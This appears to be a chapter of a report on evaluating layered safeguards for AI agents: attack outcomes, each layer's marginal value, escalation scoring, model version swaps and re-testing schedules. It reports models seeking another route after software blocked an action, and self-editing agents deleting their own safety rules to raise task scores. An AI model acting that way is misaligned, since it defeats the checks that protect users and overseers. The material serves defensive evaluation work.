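Evaluators can't always test all the safeguards together. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer can test the components separately and then combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow down an attacker. If the developer multiplies miss rates measured on different sets of cases, they are assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed's prediction was too optimistic even though they tested all their safeguards on the same requests. A developer who has to test components separately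 should at least run the same cases through each one, record which cases each misses, and test a sample on the full stack.

Each safeguard also has to be tested where it would normally run. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an organisation that sets standards for antivirus tests, covers products that may be gateways, controls inside the agent, parts of the operating system or cloud services. These receive different evidence, so a test that gave them all the same written description of an action would hide the main difference between them.

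### Four ways an attack can end

An attack success rate doesn't show what stopped the attacks that failed. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, replaces it with four outcomes. To tell them apart, Han recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and its model. The tests combined three agents with five models and three attacks, with 20 runs of each combination:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
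|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model starts and then stops by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complies, but the agent's software blocks the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeds | 243 | 27.0% |

The model stopped 64% of the attacks, and the software blocked only a quarter of the remaining 325. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so these shares don't estimate the risk to real agents. The results also depend on how the runs are graded. A language model graded each of the 900 runs twice, and a person had to settle 94 of them. For the office agent, the firm can often avoid this problem by checking the ledger.

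Two agents can have the same attack success rate and need different repairs. In this invented example, each agent faces 100 attacks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 85 | 15 |
| The model stops partway | 3 | 5 |
| The software blocks the action | 2 | 70 |
| The attack succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Blocked by the software, of those that got past the model | 2 of 12 | 70 of 80 |

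Agent A has a resistant model and weak software, so its owner should tighten permissions. Agent B's software works well but has to stop nearly every attack. Its owner should look for a more resistant model, because a single fault in the software could let 80 attacks through instead of 10.

Han's data include a contrast of this kind between two agents that each had an attack success rate of zero, though against different attacks. Hermes, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused one attack in all 20 runs. OpenClaw, running on Kimi K2.7 Code, began to comply with another every time, and Han credits OpenClaw's software with stopping the attack.

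An evaluator should record the harm done in each run as well as how the run ended. If the model sends the first of three fraudulent payments and then stops, the attack may count as a failure even though the first payment went through.

#### Who deserves the credit

The point at which an attack stops doesn't always show which safeguard stopped it. Hermes adds a warning to messages from other agents, instructing the model to treat them as untrusted. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack that Hermes had always refused succeeded 60% of the time. Han's scheme counts those refusals as the model's, and only replacing the warning revealed that they depended on text supplied by the software.

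A test should also continue after a safeguard blocks an action. Han found that when the agent's software rejected an action, the model often tried to get the same result another way. A test that ended at the first block would have recorded these runs as successes for the software.

### What a layer adds

The marginal value of a layer is the number of harmful cases that the stack catches only because the layer is there. If *J* is the joint miss rate of the full stack and *J*₋ᵢ is the rate without layer *i*, the marginal value is

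*J*₋ᵢ − *J*.

In the office agent's results, the account rule alone prevents 50 harmful outcomes, but adding it to the other layers prevents only 12 more, because the judge catches most of the other 38. The judge prevents 60 alone and adds 21, and the payment limit prevents 15 alone and adds none.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang's cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added nothing to a stack with three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught two or three of the cases that each trio of judges had missed.

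Yang doesn't conclude from this that crude lists are good safeguards. The gain is small, at two or three cases, and a list that catches so little needs other strong safeguards alongside it. But the result does mean that buyers can't tell from a vendor's claim to have cut a product's miss rate by a fifth whether their own stack will improve. They have to test the old and new versions inside that stack.

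An evaluation should also compare the additional harm a layer prevents with the legitimate work it stops. The judge prevents 21 more harms but stops 12 of the firm's 300 legitimate tasks. The test set contains equal numbers of harmful and legitimate cases. If only one task in 1,000 were harmful, the judge would stop about 570 legitimate tasks for each harm it prevented, and the firm would probably want it to escalate doubtful cases rather than end the task.

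### Cases sent to a person

An escalation neither allows an action nor stops it, so evaluators have to decide how to score it. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. The other judges sent between 2 and 17, and the rule layer sent 3. Yang calculated every result twice and lists five conclusions that depended on the scoring:

| Finding about GPT-5.5 | Review counts as caught | Review counts as not stopped |
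|---|---|---|
| Its own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, about average |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, like the rest |
| Cases it adds as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Its pairs with other judges, in multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.40 to 1.57, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from one company | 1.34 to 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 |

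The fifth conclusion is about whole stacks. On one collection, stacks of rules plus a judge did significantly better than stacks of two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons under the first scoring and in all 12 under the second. Yang calls all five changes reversals, though some of the differences only shrink. In every case, counting reviews as catches inflated the results of the judge that sent cases for review most often.

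Which scoring is right depends on the reviewer. If a judge allows a share *a* of harmful actions, escalates a share *e*, and the reviewer stops a share *h* of those, the real miss rate is

*a* + (1 − *h*)*e*.

For GPT-5.5, *a* is 1.4% and *e* is 8.4%. If the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful actions, the miss rate is about 2.3%. If the reviewer stops only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the miss rate is about 8.7%. The firm can measure *h* by adding known harmful cases to the reviewers' normal queue. If nobody reviews the queue at night, *h* is zero for any action that goes ahead before morning.

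### Which model gave the answers

A firm may think it has tested one model when it has partly tested another. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the reply that named the model.

The substitutions were also uneven across collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between the collections could have come from the models. Yang had planned to use only the answers from whichever version answered most often, but that would have left just 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang therefore kept all the answers and also reported the two versions separately.

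Versions of the same model can differ a great deal. With reviews counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and Sonnet 5 missed 95. But Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, while Sonnet 5 flagged only 4. A firm whose provider replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 would have almost no false alarms but more than four times as many misses.

The model name in the firm's settings isn't enough either. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", and every reply came from a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash. The log should contain the model named in each reply, the date, the full instructions and the number of cases per request. The number of cases matters because 10% to 16% of the Claude judges' verdicts changed when they received one case at a time instead of ten. Throughout these changes, rules and judges still missed largely different cases, while judges tended to miss the same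 ones as each other, so that finding is more robust than any single miss rate.

### Safeguards that look useless

The payment limit had no marginal value in the invented test, and it blocked three legitimate tasks. But it may be a backup that is useful only when another safeguard fails. In the same results, it prevented seven harmful outcomes when the judge was missing and six when the account rule was missing. It also caps the size of a loss, which a count of harmful cases does not measure.

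*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies this trap in agents that edit their own instructions and keep an edit if it improves their score on a batch of tasks. In one set of experiments, the agent's notes sometimes contained another person's password, and four written rules were meant to stop the agent from using it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, the rule that labelled each note with its owner's name was enough on its own, and so was the rule that told the agent to check a password against the user's own record.

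Deleting one of these rules while another remained led to new harm in only 1.6% of runs, compared with 42.2% when the deletion left the agent unprotected. One agent lost three rules this way even though its edits had to pass a check for harm. With DeepSeek, it still misused passwords in only 2.5% of runs, but the same instructions led to misuse in 57.5% of runs with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

The two models relied on different rules. Qwen depended mainly on the label giving the owner's name. In tests of several edited agents, it misused passwords in 89 of 200 runs without that label, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 2 of 200 with the label and at least one other rule. The rules that DeepSeek did not need therefore still helped Qwen.

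More testing can make the problem worse if it measures only usefulness. In another simulation, So and colleagues made one safeguard reduce the number of completed tasks by a fixed amount. When agents kept an edit only if it produced a statistically significant gain on 20 tasks, all of them remained protected. With 40 tasks, all six lost their protection, because the larger batch made the gain from deleting the safeguard statistically detectable.

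One proposal is to measure a design's margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would make harm unacceptable. The original password rules had a margin of two because either of two rules was enough to protect the agent, so both had to be removed. An evaluator approves a deletion only if the agent would stay protected after losing any one of the remaining safeguards. None of the six agents edited under this test ended up unprotected, compared with five of the six that kept every edit that improved their score. With Qwen, agents edited under the test misused passwords in 4% of runs, compared with 48% for the others.

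The danger is greatest when a firm moves to a weaker model, perhaps to save money. With two stronger models, the edited agents did little harm. All the safeguards were written instructions, so the results don't apply directly to limits enforced by software.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one model, one stack, one kind of work and one set of attacks. A change to any of them can make the result out of date:

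| Change | Example | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider serves a new version | Everything, including the tests with layers removed |
| Safeguard | Someone rewrites the judge's instructions | Every configuration with that layer |
| Work | The agent gains access to a new payment service | New cases for the service, in all configurations |
| Reviewers | The number of flags doubles | Known harmful cases in the review queue |
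| Attackers | Researchers publish a new method | Attacks on the full stack |

The firm will notice some of these changes only by testing. Suppose a full test costs *C*, unnoticed changes occur *r* times a month, and each one causes losses of *K* a month until a test finds it. If the firm tests every *T* months, a change will go unnoticed for *T*/2 months on average, so the monthly cost of tests and losses is about

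*C*/*T* + *rKT*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*C*/(*rK*)).

If a test costs £800 and an unnoticed change happens once every two years and costs the firm £2,400 a month, the firm should test every four months. If such changes happened every six months, it should test every two months. The formula assumes that the test finds the change and that the firm fixes the problem at once, so it gives only a rough schedule. AISI recommends adding a continuous signal of risk, such as ongoing tests or rewards for people who report new ways to bypass the safeguards.

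### Tests outside the firm

Nobody can run the whole ecosystem with one layer removed. A bank won't turn off its fraud monitoring so that a customer can measure its marginal value. But each operator can test its own part, and could publish the results:

| Safeguard | Possible test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Registry screening | With the registry's consent, submit inert skills that contain known warning signs | Share found, and time until the registry blocks them |
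| Agent identity | Present expired, revoked and overly broad credentials to services that check them | Share accepted, and how long services accept a revoked credential |
| Monitoring across accounts | Add invented linked payments to a copy of past records | Payments made before the first flag, and honest payees flagged |
| Incident sharing | Send a drill notice about a harmless test skill | Time until owners find and remove it |

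The drills in the last row would address a neglected area. Of the 452 safeguards in *Agents of Chaos*, 14 repair damage and only two help with recovery after an attack.

A bank can also estimate a new monitor's marginal value without switching off any safeguards. It can record which payments the monitor would have blocked, let its existing checks decide which payments go through, and later count the frauds that only the monitor flagged.

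Planted cases test only the dangers that someone thought of. To estimate how many harmful skills a registry still contains, two teams could search it separately. If one finds *n*₁ harmful skills, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If one team finds 40 skills, the other finds 30, and 12 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 58 different skills, so about 42 remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both tend to find the obvious skills, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Similarly, two judges that tend to miss the same cases protect less well than their separate miss rates suggest.

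A firm and its bank have to cooperate to measure what they both miss. They could agree on a set of invented payments, give each payment a shared case number, and run the set through the office agent in test mode and through a copy of the bank's monitor. Comparing the two lists of misses would give a joint miss rate without either side sharing its real records.
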